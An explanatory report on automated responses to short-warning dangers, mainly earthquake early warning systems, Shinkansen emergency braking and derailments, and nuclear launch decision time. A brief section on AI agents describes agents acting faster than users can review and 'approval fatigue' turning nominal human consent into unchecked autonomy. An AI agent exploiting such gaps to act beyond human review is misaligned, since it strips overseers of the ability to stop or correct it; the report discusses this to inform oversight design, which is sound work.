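# Pre-delegated and automated responses when warning lasts only seconds or minutes

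## What it means to decide before the warning comes

Some dangers can be detected only seconds or minutes before they do harm. People who face them usually decide on the response beforehand and leave a machine, or someone acting on standing orders, to carry it out. Pre-delegation means giving someone or something authority in advance to act under stated conditions. A response is automated when a machine acts without a person approving it at that moment. Engineers have built such responses for railways in earthquake-prone areas, stock exchanges and large computer networks. The United States adopted some for nuclear war and later withdrew them. The same design problem now arises with AI systems that act through software faster than anyone can follow.

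On San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) railway, a server takes in readings from more than a hundred seismic stations every second. When the shaking it calculates passes a set intensity, trains begin slowing to 27 miles an hour without waiting for a human to respond, according to BART's *Earthquake Safety*. The United States instead leaves the decision to launch nuclear weapons to the president alone, and has shortened the steps before and after it. Lewis estimates in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that a president warned of incoming missiles would have two to three minutes at best to weigh that decision, out of a missile flight of about thirty minutes.

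### The time budget

One subtraction applies to both. Warning time is the interval between the first detectable sign of a danger and the harm. Detecting the danger uses up part of it, passing the news on uses up more, and so does carrying out the response. Decision time is what remains:

decision time = warning time − (detection + communication + execution)

Carrying out the response can take longer than any other step. A BART train needs about 20 seconds to slow from 70 to 27 miles an hour. The railway expects at most 50 seconds of warning, for earthquakes at the far edge of the monitored region, which would leave a controller perhaps 30 seconds to decide. But the Napa earthquake of 2014 gave BART only 8 seconds, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS). That was 12 seconds too few for a person or a machine to slow a train from 70 to 27 miles an hour before the shaking arrived. A machine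 can, however, start braking at once. At an even rate of braking, it would take about 17 miles an hour off the train's speed in 8 seconds, while a controller who spent those seconds deciding would not have slowed the train at all.

When the result is near zero or below it, the decision has to be made in advance. The threshold depends on the kind of decision. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, puts the reaction time of a person supervising a machine at one second or less if they are watching a single critical function, and at several seconds if they are busy with another task. Those figures cover noticing a fault and responding to it. Judging whether a warning is true, or choosing between courses of action, takes far longer, so thirty seconds may be ample time to apply a brake but too little to decide whether to go to war.

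The time budget is also partly a matter of choice. Designers can put sensors nearer the source, speed up the response, or sometimes pick a response that still works after the harm has begun. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified US documents, includes a Carter administration argument that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but should not, as a matter of policy, have to. The objection is to the plan that creates the deadline, which a state can avoid if its weapons can survive an attack and be fired afterwards.

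### How much time each field allows

Earthquake warning works because stations close to the source detect the earthquake first and data links carry the alert faster than the shaking travels. It gives seconds of warning, or tens of seconds at a distance, and none near the epicentre.

In the nuclear case, satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine about a minute after launch, and a missile from Russia takes roughly half an hour to arrive. The president has fewer than ten of those minutes to deliberate. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) estimates about seven, more than Lewis does.

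Stock exchanges have rules, called circuit breakers, that halt trading when prices move by a set amount. A single stock's price can move sharply in seconds, and a whole market can fall steeply in minutes.

In software operations, the danger is often the operator's own faulty update, which can reach every machine that accepts it within minutes. Here the people at risk can give themselves more warning by releasing changes slowly.

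An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, often many in a row without approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent more broadly as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and acts within an environment. This definition is useful because it separates the model from its tools, which an operator can cut off while leaving the model running. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, describes agent systems as capable of planning and of autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, includes only systems that can make consequential decisions without continuous user input.

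It is hard to state how much time an AI agent leaves people to respond, because nothing like the speed of a wave or the flight time of a missile determines it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents that generate intermediate actions faster than their users can meaningfully review them. According to NIST, agents can also now work autonomously for hours. A harmful command may therefore take effect as soon as it runs, hours before anyone looks.

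### Who acts, and on whose authority

The FAA chapter reproduces a ten-level scale of automation, from a system that offers no help to one that acts without human intervention. For dangers with short warning, four arrangements of people and machines cover most cases.

A person can still make the decision if the options are prepared in advance. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the "black book" of strike options that travels with the US president. Planners choose the targets, match weapons to them and obtain legal review long before any crisis, then revise the plans as the targets change, so this work doesn't use up the warning time. But it also narrows the president's choice. Planners could put together a small new strike during a crisis, but not one that needed hundreds of weapons, so the people who prepared the options have already made part of the president's decision.

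A subordinate can act on standing authority. Instructions that President Eisenhower approved in 1959 let certain commanders use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they had no time or means to reach the president. Metrolink, a passenger railway in Southern California, adopted a much milder version in 2021, in which automated messages instruct train crews to slow or stop when an earthquake alert arrives, as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. In both cases, the person authorized or instructed to act can still assess the situation and decide not to. But that person also needs time to receive the message and react, and by 2022 Metrolink was testing a link that would apply the brakes directly.

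A machine can act unless a person stops it, which on the FAA's scale is the level at which the user has a limited time to veto an action before the system executes it. How much control the veto gives a person depends on the length of the window and on whether anyone is watching. The FAA chapter advises against giving anyone a pure monitoring task for longer than 20 minutes at a stretch, because laboratory studies have found that attention slips within that time. A ten-second window to veto an event that comes once in several years gives a person almost no control.

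A machine can also act alone, as BART's server does. According to BART, ground sensors along the track used to ring an alarm bell in the control centre, and supervisors then decided whether to radio the drivers to brake.

For AI agents, the developer chooses among these arrangements. Feng and colleagues sort agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They argue that a developer can set this level independently of the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every step. However, Mitchell and colleagues point to "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. A system designed to require a person's consent can therefore end up acting alone in effect, even though nobody chose that.

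The FAA chapter also contains a rule that automation should do no more than suggest a preferred course of action for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. When the stakes are high and the evidence is doubtful, this rule conflicts with the need for a fast automated response to a short warning. The conflict is slight on a railway, where an unnecessary slowdown does little harm, but direct in nuclear command. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, observe that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. A railway supervisor who no longer orders the braking, for example, still has to judge when the trains may run again.

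### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm is a warning of a danger that is not there, and a missed alarm is a real danger for which no warning came in time. The two are linked because sensors measure quantities, such as ground motion or heat, that both real dangers and harmless events can produce. Somebody has to set the threshold for an alarm, and a lower threshold catches more of the faint but real events but also lets in more noise. A system built only to minimise misses is therefore likely to have frequent false alarms, and according to the FAA chapter, people then tend to ignore the alarm or turn it off.

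The rarer the danger, the larger the share of alarms that are false, even with a good detector. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of real events and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and the danger comes once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Over that period, the detector produces roughly one true alarm and ten false ones, so any single alarm has about a 9 per cent chance of being real.

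A better sensor can reduce both false alarms and missed alarms, and so can a second sensor that works on a different physical principle. US missile warning compares data from satellites, which detect heat, with data from ground radars. On Blair's timeline, the radars begin to confirm an attack about ten minutes after launch, a third of the way through the missiles' flight. Waiting for better evidence leaves less time to decide, so false alarms, missed alarms and delay have to be set together.

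The right balance between speed and accuracy depends on what the warning is for. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 document of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces; later rules may have replaced it. For missiles aimed at troops in a region, the command wants the fastest possible report and accepts more false ones, since the troops mainly need to react before impact. For an attack on the United States, the standard is close to error-free, because the warning may lead to a nuclear launch. Commanders can adjust the balance, but no setting eliminates anomalous reports.

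The Carnegie Endowment (2019) argues that the time pressure of launching under attack creates both a risk that a president will fail to respond to a real attack and a risk that the president will respond to a false warning with nuclear weapons.

### What makes an action reversible

An action is reversible if people can undo it when the warning proves false, and if little of value is lost before they do. A train that slows for a false warning loses a few minutes. An intercontinental missile launch is irreversible because crews can neither disarm nor recall the missile in flight.

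Reversibility decides how good the evidence has to be. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true, *L* the harm that acting prevents if it is true, and *C* the cost of acting if it is false. Acting pays on average when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which comes to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a needless stop does one unit of harm and a timely one prevents a hundred, stopping is justified when the warning has more than about a 1 per cent chance of being true. The hypothetical detector's warnings are true 9 per cent of the time, so they are worth acting on. If acting wrongly does as much harm as failing to act, the warning has to be more likely true than false. The formula is only as reliable as the figures used in it, and nobody has reliable figures for nuclear war. It still shows why a trigger prone to false alarms can be acceptable when the action does little harm and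 can be reversed.

With AI agents, it helps to distinguish what the agent does from what the operator does to stop it. *How are AI agents used? (2026)*, a survey of 177,436 tools published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, separates tools that read or analyse data from tools that change something outside the agent. Most of the tools that change things do medium-stakes work such as editing files, and some carry out financial transactions. An operator with a backup can restore an edited file, but a payment is harder to recover, and private data that an agent has made public stays known. Stopping the agent is usually easy to undo by comparison, though stopping it partway through a job can also cause damage. This suggests setting a low threshold for stopping an agent and a high one for granting it the more dangerous tools.

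### Questions to put to any such system

Deciding before the warning comes means settling four things in advance. The first is how much decision time is left after the subtraction, in the worst case as well as the typical one. The second is the action, which has to take effect within that time, and the losses it causes in a false alarm matter as much as its benefits in a real one. The third is the trigger, including which measurement to use, at what threshold, and with how much confirmation. The fourth is what people will still do: choose from a menu, act on standing orders, hold a veto, or only write the rules beforehand.

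Someone also has to decide that the danger is over and the system can restart, usually with more time than the original warning allowed but often with incomplete evidence. At BART, the procedure depends on the size of the earthquake. Trains return to regular speed in under five minutes after a small one. After a large one, BART says, operators hold their trains or take them slowly to the next station, and normal service resumes only after staff have inspected the track.

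## How many seconds an earthquake warning gives, and where it gives none

BART had 8 seconds of warning in the Napa earthquake and expects 50 at most. The difference is mostly due to distance. Earthquake waves travel at a few kilometres per second, so every extra 10 km from the source adds a few seconds of warning. BART expects no early warning for earthquakes centred within its region.

### P-waves and S-waves

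An earthquake begins when rock starts to slip along a fault at an underground point called the hypocentre. The point on the surface directly above it is the epicentre. P-waves (primary waves) and S-waves (secondary waves) leave the hypocentre at the same time. P-waves push and pull the ground in the direction they travel, while S-waves move it at right angles to their path, as Alaska Native News' *New funding advances earthquake early warning for Alaska* explains. P-waves are faster but do less damage. If P-waves travel at 6 km/s and S-waves at 3.5 km/s, the S-waves fall about a second further behind every 8 km.

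A warning network uses the P-wave to forecast the S-wave's shaking. It can't warn people near the source before the P-wave reaches them, because the P-wave's arrival at a sensor is the first evidence of the earthquake. Farther out, a warning can arrive before both waves, but the S-wave matters more because strong shaking usually arrives with it. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, checked this against 48,841 earthquake recordings. Only 6 per cent of the recordings showed very strong shaking, above 20 per cent of the acceleration of gravity, before the S-wave arrived.

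A building can also use its own sensor instead of a network. The warning can then last no longer than the gap between the P-wave and the S-wave, which is about 7 seconds at 60 km from the hypocentre. A network adds the time the P-wave takes to travel from the stations near the source to the building. Close to the epicentre, the building's own sensor may give more warning because it doesn't have to wait for data from other stations.

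### How ShakeAlert produces an alert

The USGS, with universities and other partners, runs ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system for California, Oregon and Washington. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that went live in March 2024, when about 1,400 seismic stations supplied it with data. The network has grown since. All 569 stations planned for Washington and Oregon are now complete, according to the University of Washington's *With ShakeAlert installations complete, researchers explore offshore expansion* (2026). California's system has 1,064 sensors, according to a statement from the governor's office in EIN Presswire's *California’s earthquake warning system notified over one million people*. If California's count of sensors is comparable to the other states' count of stations, the total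 is now above 1,600.

When the P-wave reaches the stations, they send their readings to one of four processing centres, where an algorithm called EPIC looks for P-wave arrivals at four or more stations. EPIC uses at most the first four or five seconds of P-wave at each station to estimate the earthquake's location and its magnitude, which is its size at the source.

A second algorithm, FinDer, keeps taking in new data. It treats the earthquake as a line along a fault instead of a single point, so it can follow a rupture as it lengthens. A third, GFAST-PGD, measures how far the ground has moved at roughly 950 satellite-positioning stations. Its magnitude estimate is used only once it reaches 7.

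The software combines these estimates and forecasts the intensity of shaking at each place. Intensity on the Modified Mercalli scale describes how hard the ground shakes at a particular place, so it varies across the area of an earthquake that has a single magnitude. Intensity 4 is light shaking and intensity 6 is strong. ShakeAlert publishes a message if the magnitude and intensity in the forecast pass certain minimums. For a shallow earthquake under a dense part of the network, it typically does this 4 to 6 seconds after the slip begins. For an offshore earthquake, it often takes 10 to 20 seconds.

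Delivering the message takes additional time, which depends on the channel. Many users with an internet connection receive it less than a second after publication. MyShake, a phone app, takes 2 to 5 seconds. Wireless Emergency Alerts, which the US government sends to phones over mobile networks, took from 4 seconds to tens of seconds in a 2019 test, the latest that McGuire and colleagues cite. These alerts often arrived after the shaking had started, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025).

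### The blind zone

The blind zone is the area around the epicentre where the S-wave arrives before the alert. Call the time from the start of the earthquake to the delivery of the alert *t*, the speed of the S-wave *v* and the depth of the hypocentre *h*. By time *t* the S-wave has spread into a sphere of radius *vt* around the hypocentre. That sphere meets the surface in a circle around the epicentre, and by Pythagoras the circle's radius is

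*r* = √((*vt*)² − *h*²)

Anyone inside the circle feels the S-wave first. Outside it, at a distance *d* from the epicentre, the warning is the S-wave's travel time minus the alert time:

warning = √(*d*² + *h*²) / *v* − *t*

Suppose the hypocentre is 8 km deep, the stations needed for an alert are 10 km from the epicentre, and processing and delivery together take 4 seconds. The P-wave travels √(10² + 8²), or 12.8 km, to the stations, which takes 2.1 seconds at 6 km/s, so the alert arrives 6.1 seconds after the earthquake starts. By then the S-wave has travelled about 21.5 km at 3.5 km/s, which gives a blind zone with a radius of about 20 km around the epicentre. Someone 60 km from the epicentre gets about 11 seconds of warning.

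The same arithmetic shows the effect of denser stations and faster delivery:

| Stations' distance from epicentre | Processing and delivery | Alert arrives | Radius of blind zone | Warning at 60 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 4 s | 6.1 s | 20 km | 11.2 s |
| 5 km | 4 s | 5.6 s | 18 km | 11.7 s |
| 10 km | 2 s | 4.1 s | 12 km | 13.2 s |
| 5 km | 2 s | 3.6 s | 10 km | 13.7 s |
| 40 km | 4 s | 10.8 s | 37 km | 6.5 s |
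| 10 km | 10 s | 12.1 s | 42 km | 5.2 s |

Where stations are already close together, adding more stations gives little extra warning, because the P-wave still has to travel up from the hypocentre. Filling a large gap in the network adds several seconds of warning. Cutting two seconds from processing and delivery adds only two seconds of warning at 60 km, but it shrinks the area of the blind zone by almost two thirds.

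The formula gives a best case because it assumes that the first alert covers everyone who needs it and that damaging motion begins with the S-wave. When McGuire and colleagues replayed recordings of two magnitude 7.1 earthquakes through the current software, warning was possible only from about 30 km away, even without delivery delays. People also need time to act, and McGuire and colleagues allow 5 to 15 seconds for someone to drop, take cover and hold on. In the worked example, a person has to be at least about 38 km from the epicentre to get 5 seconds of warning and about 74 km away to get 15.

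USGS's *What if the ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System Had Been Operating* (2019) is a thought experiment about the magnitude 6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989, and it shows that warning time depends heavily on how the alert is delivered. The earthquake begins south of San Francisco Bay, and the first alert comes 8 seconds later. Delivery takes another 1 second to BART's computers, 4 seconds to phone apps and 8 seconds to phones that rely on wireless emergency alerts. Phone users in Santa Cruz, Monterey and San Jose feel the shaking before any alert arrives. BART's trains begin slowing 9 seconds after the earthquake begins, which is 20 to 25 seconds before the strongest shaking in San Francisco and Oakland. App users near the worst damage in those two cities get 15 to 20 seconds of warning.

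### Why the size is unknown at the start

In that experiment the estimated magnitude was 5.5 at 8 seconds and had reached 6.3 by 22 seconds. Software causes part of the delay, but much of it comes from the earthquake itself. Slip begins at one point and spreads along the fault, and the final magnitude depends on how far it spreads. Minson and colleagues cite studies in which the first waves of small and large earthquakes looked alike. They conclude that a warning system can observe an earthquake growing but can't predict its final size. In the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011, for instance, Japan's system raised its estimate step by step as the rupture grew.

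Larger earthquakes take longer to grow. Minson and colleagues model an earthquake's duration as proportional to the cube root of its seismic moment, which combines the area of the fault that slips with the distance it moves. Each extra unit of magnitude multiplies the moment by about 32, and so the duration by about 3.2. A magnitude 5 earthquake lasts about a second, and a magnitude 8 earthquake lasts more than half a minute.

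They then generously assume that a perfect system could recognise an earthquake's final size halfway through it. The rate at which an earthquake releases its seismic moment tends to rise and fall symmetrically, so if the rate is still rising, the earthquake will probably last at least twice as long as it has so far.

Even this perfect system, with no delays for data or delivery, would sometimes give almost no warning. It could warn people 25 km away of light shaking after half a second, because a magnitude 5 earthquake is enough to cause it there. To warn people 65 km away of shaking at 10 per cent of gravity, it would have to wait about 18 seconds, until it was clear that a magnitude 8 was developing. An S-wave covers 65 km in just under 19 seconds, so the warning would come only about a second before the wave.

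Minson and colleagues also modelled a magnitude 8 rupture that starts off the northern California coast and runs down the San Andreas fault towards San Francisco. This is close to the best case for early warning, because the earthquake begins far from a big city and takes more than a minute to reach it. A user in San Francisco who wanted an alert only when the forecast shaking reached 20 per cent of gravity would get about 8 seconds. A threshold of 10 per cent would give 19 seconds, and one of 2 per cent would give 48. At the time of the 48-second alert, however, the earthquake is still only a magnitude 7 and is more likely to stop than to reach the city.

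A user can get more warning time by acting on a forecast of weaker shaking, but will also get more unnecessary alerts. Minson, Baltay Sundstrom and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy*, found this to be the best strategy overall because it also results in fewer missed alerts.

ShakeAlert's results also show longer warnings for those who act on a forecast of weaker shaking. In the replay of the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake in Japan, some places that later shook strongly would have had 20 to 40 seconds of warning if they acted on a forecast of intensity 4. If they waited for a forecast of intensity 5, the longest warnings would have been about 15 to 20 seconds. According to McGuire and colleagues, the area forecast to reach intensity 4 extends 100 km from the epicentre once the estimated magnitude is 5.6, which the first alert in a large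 earthquake often exceeds. The area for intensity 5 doesn't extend that far until the estimate reaches about 6.7, typically 5 to 10 seconds later.

For up to 5 seconds after the first alert, the current software limits alerts to places within 100 km of the earthquake. People nearby get an alert based on a fast, rough estimate, while those farther away usually have time to wait for a better one. During a magnitude 5.5 earthquake near Prattville, California, in 2023, the first magnitude estimate was 6.4, and five seconds later it had fallen to 5.5. The delay kept wireless alerts from going to Sacramento unnecessarily.

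### Warning times in real earthquakes

ShakeAlert performed poorly in its first major test, the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of July 2019. Data arrived late, and the software gave too much weight to EPIC's early estimate. Only 25 to 30 per cent of the places with intensity 6 shaking could have received a usable warning, of roughly 5 to 10 seconds. No recording site at intensity 7 or above could have received one, even with instant delivery.

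Early warning worked better in the magnitude 6.4 Ferndale earthquake of 2022. Not counting delivery delays, places that reached intensity 8 had 0 to 12 seconds of warning before strong shaking, and places that reached intensity 6 had 0 to 23 seconds. Because warning times varied so much within each group, an earthquake's average warning time is a poor guide to how much warning any one user will get.

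In December 2024 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino, in northern California, where few stations are near the source. Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, report that readings from most stations arrived within 2 seconds, but the first solution came 15 seconds after the earthquake began and estimated the magnitude at 5.6. An S-wave travelling at 3.5 km/s covers more than 50 km in that time. Because the earthquake was offshore, part of the blind zone lay under the sea. The maximum warning before shaking of intensity 6 or more ranged from 5 to 55 seconds.

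Warnings can be much longer if the evaluation counts weak shaking. Google's Android system detects earthquakes with the motion sensors in people's phones. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026) evaluates the system's performance in the 2025 magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Marmara Ereğlisi, Turkey. It divides the region into cells about 20 km across, weights them by population and measures the time from the first alert covering a cell to the arrival of the S-wave at its centre. Alerts that arrive after the S-wave have their own category, separate from missed alerts.

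Android detected the earthquake 5.3 seconds after it began and alerted more than 16 million users. For weak shaking, intensity 3, the median warning was 56 seconds and the longest was 150. According to *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, people nearer the source got shorter warnings. The 56-second median isn't comparable to the Cape Mendocino figures, because most people who feel only intensity 3 are far from the source and in little danger.

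In a Google survey of more than 1.5 million people who had received Android earthquake alerts, 36 per cent said the alert came before they noticed any shaking, 28 per cent said during the shaking and 23 per cent said afterwards, according to Scimex's *Android's quake detection provides early warning for a third of users*.

### Where the shaking is worst

Critics of early warning can point out that alerts have the least time to arrive near the fault, where shaking is generally strongest. Minson and colleagues expect useful warnings of strong ground motion only in rare cases. The ShakeAlert tests give this some support. McGuire and colleagues used recordings of shallow earthquakes from the US West Coast and Japan, in which roughly 70 per cent of the sites that reached intensity 8 or above were within about 30 km of the epicentre, where alerts tend to come too late.

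McGuire and colleagues reply that the blind zone surrounds the epicentre, but the strongest shaking in a large earthquake may be elsewhere. A long rupture carries strong shaking far along the fault, and soft ground can amplify it at a distance. The strongest ground motion recorded in the Ferndale earthquake was more than 43 km from the epicentre, at a site that had 12 seconds of warning. In a replay of Japan's magnitude 8.3 Tokachi-Oki earthquake of 2003, a site more than 120 km from the epicentre had over 40 seconds of warning before shaking reached intensity 9, although many places closer in shook less. In the Kumamoto earthquake, most sites that reached intensity 7 would have had 10 seconds or more.

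These replays leave out the time needed to collect data and deliver alerts, typically about 5 seconds, so some of the shorter warnings would disappear in practice. Minson and colleagues mostly count the time between a forecast of a given level of shaking and the arrival of that same level, whereas McGuire and colleagues count from a forecast of light shaking to the arrival of strong shaking. The longer warnings McGuire and colleagues report therefore depend on users who will act on a forecast of light shaking and accept many alerts that strong shaking doesn't follow. For people close to the epicentre of a moderate earthquake, the objection holds under either measure.

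Great offshore earthquakes offer the best chance of a long warning, but they begin where ShakeAlert has no sensors. The main danger in the Pacific Northwest is the Cascadia subduction zone, a fault off the coast where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. Seabed sensors need costly cables to send their data in time. Japan built a network of these sensors after 2011, which lengthened earthquake warnings by about 20 seconds, according to WTOP News' *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (2026). Zoe Krauss, a researcher at the University of Washington, found in simulations that even a few such sensors would warn millions of people earlier of an offshore earthquake. A handful already operate off Oregon and Vancouver Island, but none yet supplies data to ShakeAlert.

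## Choosing actions a machine may take alone

An action is suitable for a machine to take alone if it takes effect in the time available, does little harm in a false alarm, and leaves people and equipment in a state that is safe to stay in. The harm from a false alarm includes the work of getting everything running again, which is easy to overlook.

### Trains, doors, valves and lifts

Slowing a train does well on all three counts. Braking starts at once, a needless slowdown delays the train by only a few minutes, and a slow train can still reach a station. Slowing also helps even if there is too little time to finish it, because a train that has lost a third of its speed is already safer. A lift sent to the next floor helps its passengers only if it gets there in time.

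Opening a fire-station door is an easy choice too, because shaking can bend the frame and trap the engines inside, while after a false alarm a firefighter only has to close the door. Early-warning systems in California already open some fire-station doors. The motor takes several seconds to raise the door, so a station near the epicentre may not get it open in time.

It is safer to send a lift to the nearest floor, open the doors and keep it there than to cut the motor, which could leave passengers between floors for hours. Reaching a floor takes longer than cutting the motor, especially in a tall building where some lifts pass many floors without an opening. If the lift can restart by itself, a false alarm means a short wait for passengers. If a technician has to inspect each lift first, one false alarm across a city could keep lifts out of service all day.

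A gas valve can close in about a second, and closing it helps even after shaking has begun, because leaking gas can feed fires for hours. Restoring the supply is much slower, because pilot flames go out when the gas stops, and someone may have to check each appliance before it comes back on. This is a nuisance for one building but could mean thousands of visits across a district, so it makes sense to close a district's valve only when instruments measure strong shaking there, not on a forecast alone.

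Closing the outlet of a water tank saves the water if pipes break downstream, but firefighters may need that water within minutes. A utility with two tanks could close one and leave the other connected to the hydrants.

Stopping some industrial processes is itself dangerous. A chemical reactor can keep producing heat after its supply of raw material stops, so its cooling has to keep running. Molten material can solidify in the pipes. A process plant needs a shutdown sequence that may take hours, and a few seconds of warning allows only the first steps, such as closing the feed of a flammable or toxic substance.

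BART's automatic earthquake response only slows trains, so a train in the Transbay Tube under San Francisco Bay can keep moving towards the exit. After an earthquake, BART holds its trains in place for at least five minutes, but it exempts those in the tube and in the Caldecott Tunnel. BART considers the tube structurally sound, but engineers predict that its shell and concrete liner would crack in a very large, very rare earthquake. In 2016 BART awarded a contract for an inner steel shell and new pumps to deal with the risk of flooding.

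### How a Shinkansen brakes

Japan's high-speed trains, the Shinkansen, brake for earthquakes without any action by the driver. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Train Derailment Accident in the premises of Sendai station* (2013) describes the system used by East Japan Railway Company (JR East), which has seismometers along its tracks and on the coast. When the system forecasts damaging shaking from a seismometer's readings, or a seismometer measures strong shaking, the system signals substations to cut power to the overhead wires. Equipment on each train detects the loss of power and applies the emergency brake.

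Because loss of power is the signal to brake, one substation can stop every train it feeds. Trains also brake if the earthquake brings down the wire, but an ordinary power fault stops them too.

The system at first reacted only to S-waves. Sawaji, Sasaki and Matsubara report in *The Appliance of Science* that after the 1995 earthquake devastated Kobe, the railway wanted to act sooner, and from 1998 it added detection of the faster P-waves. A seismometer near the source now uses the P-wave to estimate the earthquake's distance, direction and magnitude, and the system cuts the power only where it predicts damage. The S-wave trigger remains as a backup in case the P-wave estimate fails.

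The backstop proved necessary in the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 11 March 2011. A coastal seismometer at Kinkazan detected the P-wave, but its estimate of the earthquake was too low to trigger a power cut. The system cut power near Sendai when the same seismometer measured shaking above 120 gal, about 12 per cent of the acceleration of gravity. The Japan Transport Safety Board attributes that shaking to the S-wave. The trains still got an early warning because the seismometer was closer to the source than they were.

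JR East has since moved its detection still closer to offshore earthquakes. It says it connected the first seabed seismometers in November 2017 and a much larger group in January 2019. In March 2024 it introduced a faster system, which cut the average time between detecting an earthquake and applying the brakes from 3.9 seconds to 1.3. A train at 320 km/h covers 89 metres a second, so saving 2.6 seconds shortens its stopping distance by about 230 metres, which matches the figure reported by Nordot, a Japanese news platform. Shinkansen trains already made about 20 earthquake-related stops a year, and JR East expected the more sensitive system to add about four.

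### The derailments of 2004, 2011 and 2022

Three JR East trains have derailed in earthquakes at very different speeds:

| | Niigata, 2004 | Sendai, 2011 | Fukushima, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed before braking | about 204 km/h | about 72 km/h | 154 km/h |
| Speed at derailment | about 200 km/h | about 14 km/h | 0 km/h |
| Axles derailed | 22 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 60 of 68 |

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Train Derailment Accident between Kumamoto station and Kumamoto General Train Depot* (2017) covers another case, involving a train on the Kyushu Shinkansen, which a different company runs.

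The Niigata train had almost no warning. It was 9.6 km from the epicentre of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake about 13 km deep. At the wave speeds used earlier, the P-wave reached the train less than three seconds after the earthquake began, and the S-wave followed about two seconds later. The train slowed by only about 4 km/h before it derailed. Even at the Fukushima train's average braking rate, it would have needed more than 40 seconds to stop.

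According to JR East's *Report on the Investigation of the Joetsu Shinkansen Derailment* (2008), shaking then threw 11 axles off the rails, and another 11 came off after derailed wheels broke the track. Parts under the train pinched the rails against the wheels, which probably kept the train in line until it stopped. Nobody on board died, but that depended partly on equipment that engineers hadn't designed for this purpose.

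One Shinkansen derailed in the 2011 earthquake, contrary to many accounts. It was a ten-car test train entering Sendai station with a driver and 12 inspectors on board. Its recorder shows that the train was travelling at 72.2 km/h when it detected the loss of power. Fifteen seconds later it had slowed to 14.6 km/h, around the point where it derailed, and it stopped less than three seconds after that. The two axles at the front of the fourth car left the rails, and nobody was hurt.

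The Japan Transport Safety Board estimated that the train's brakes came on only about a second before the main shock reached it. But the earthquake was 172 km away and the shaking built up gradually, taking about 10 seconds to exceed 100 gal. The train had lost 96 per cent of its kinetic energy by the time it derailed, about 13 seconds after the main shock arrived. A short warning was therefore far more valuable than it could have been in Niigata, where violent shaking arrived almost at once.

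The claim that no Shinkansen derailed is true of trains carrying passengers. Reports also disagree about how many trains stopped safely, mostly because they count different things. The Japan Transport Safety Board counts 33 trains in operation on the line from Tokyo to Shin-Aomori, 10 of them standing at stations, which leaves 23. On the most strongly shaken part of the line, between Utsunomiya and Morioka, it counts 16 trains besides the test train, 10 of them running between stations. Sawaji and colleagues report 19 trains in operation with passengers on board. Empty trains may explain some of the difference between 19 and 23, but neither the Board nor Sawaji and colleagues say so.

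Several of the passenger trains were travelling at about 270 km/h when the power went off. According to Sawaji and colleagues, two trains in the first section to lose power had slowed to about 100 km/h before the strongest shaking arrived.

After a Tohoku Shinkansen train derailed in the Fukushima earthquake of 16 March 2022, it was at first unclear whether the brakes had stopped it in time. The next day, an investigator said the train had probably derailed just before or after stopping, according to The Nation Thailand's *Tohoku Shinkansen possibly derailed by quake's 2nd jolt* (2022). The final investigation found that the train was already stationary when the magnitude 7.4 main shock struck, because a magnitude 6.1 earthquake about two minutes earlier had triggered its brakes.

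According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's full report on that accident, *鉄道事故調査報告書* (2024), the train braked automatically from 154 km/h at 23:34:46.6. The driver thought the loss of power was an ordinary outage and applied the emergency brake by hand 0.8 seconds later. The train took 32 seconds to stop, and the main shock began 74 seconds after that.

Six of the 75 passengers had minor injuries. Several said the shaking had thrown them against armrests or onto the floor, and stopping the train could not have prevented that.

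### What the guards and viaducts did

Brakes can reduce the damage from a derailment, but they can't always prevent one. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *東日本旅客鉄道株式会社 東北新幹線 列車脱線事故* (2024), a set of slides on the Fukushima investigation, explains how a stationary train came off the rails. The track shook from side to side and made the cars roll, and deflating air springs made the rolling worse. Wheels on one side lifted and crossed the rail. The investigators think the cars would have moved in much the same way at a higher speed. Because the brakes had already stopped the train, its cars derailed while stationary instead of at 154 km/h.

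After the Niigata accident, JR East fitted its trains with L-shaped guides below the axles. If a wheel comes off the rail, the guide catches on the rail and limits how far the car can slide sideways, but it does not prevent the derailment itself. Scrape marks at Sendai suggest that a guide caught the rail and pulled one of the derailed axles back towards the track. However, the train was almost at a standstill, so this was not a demanding test.

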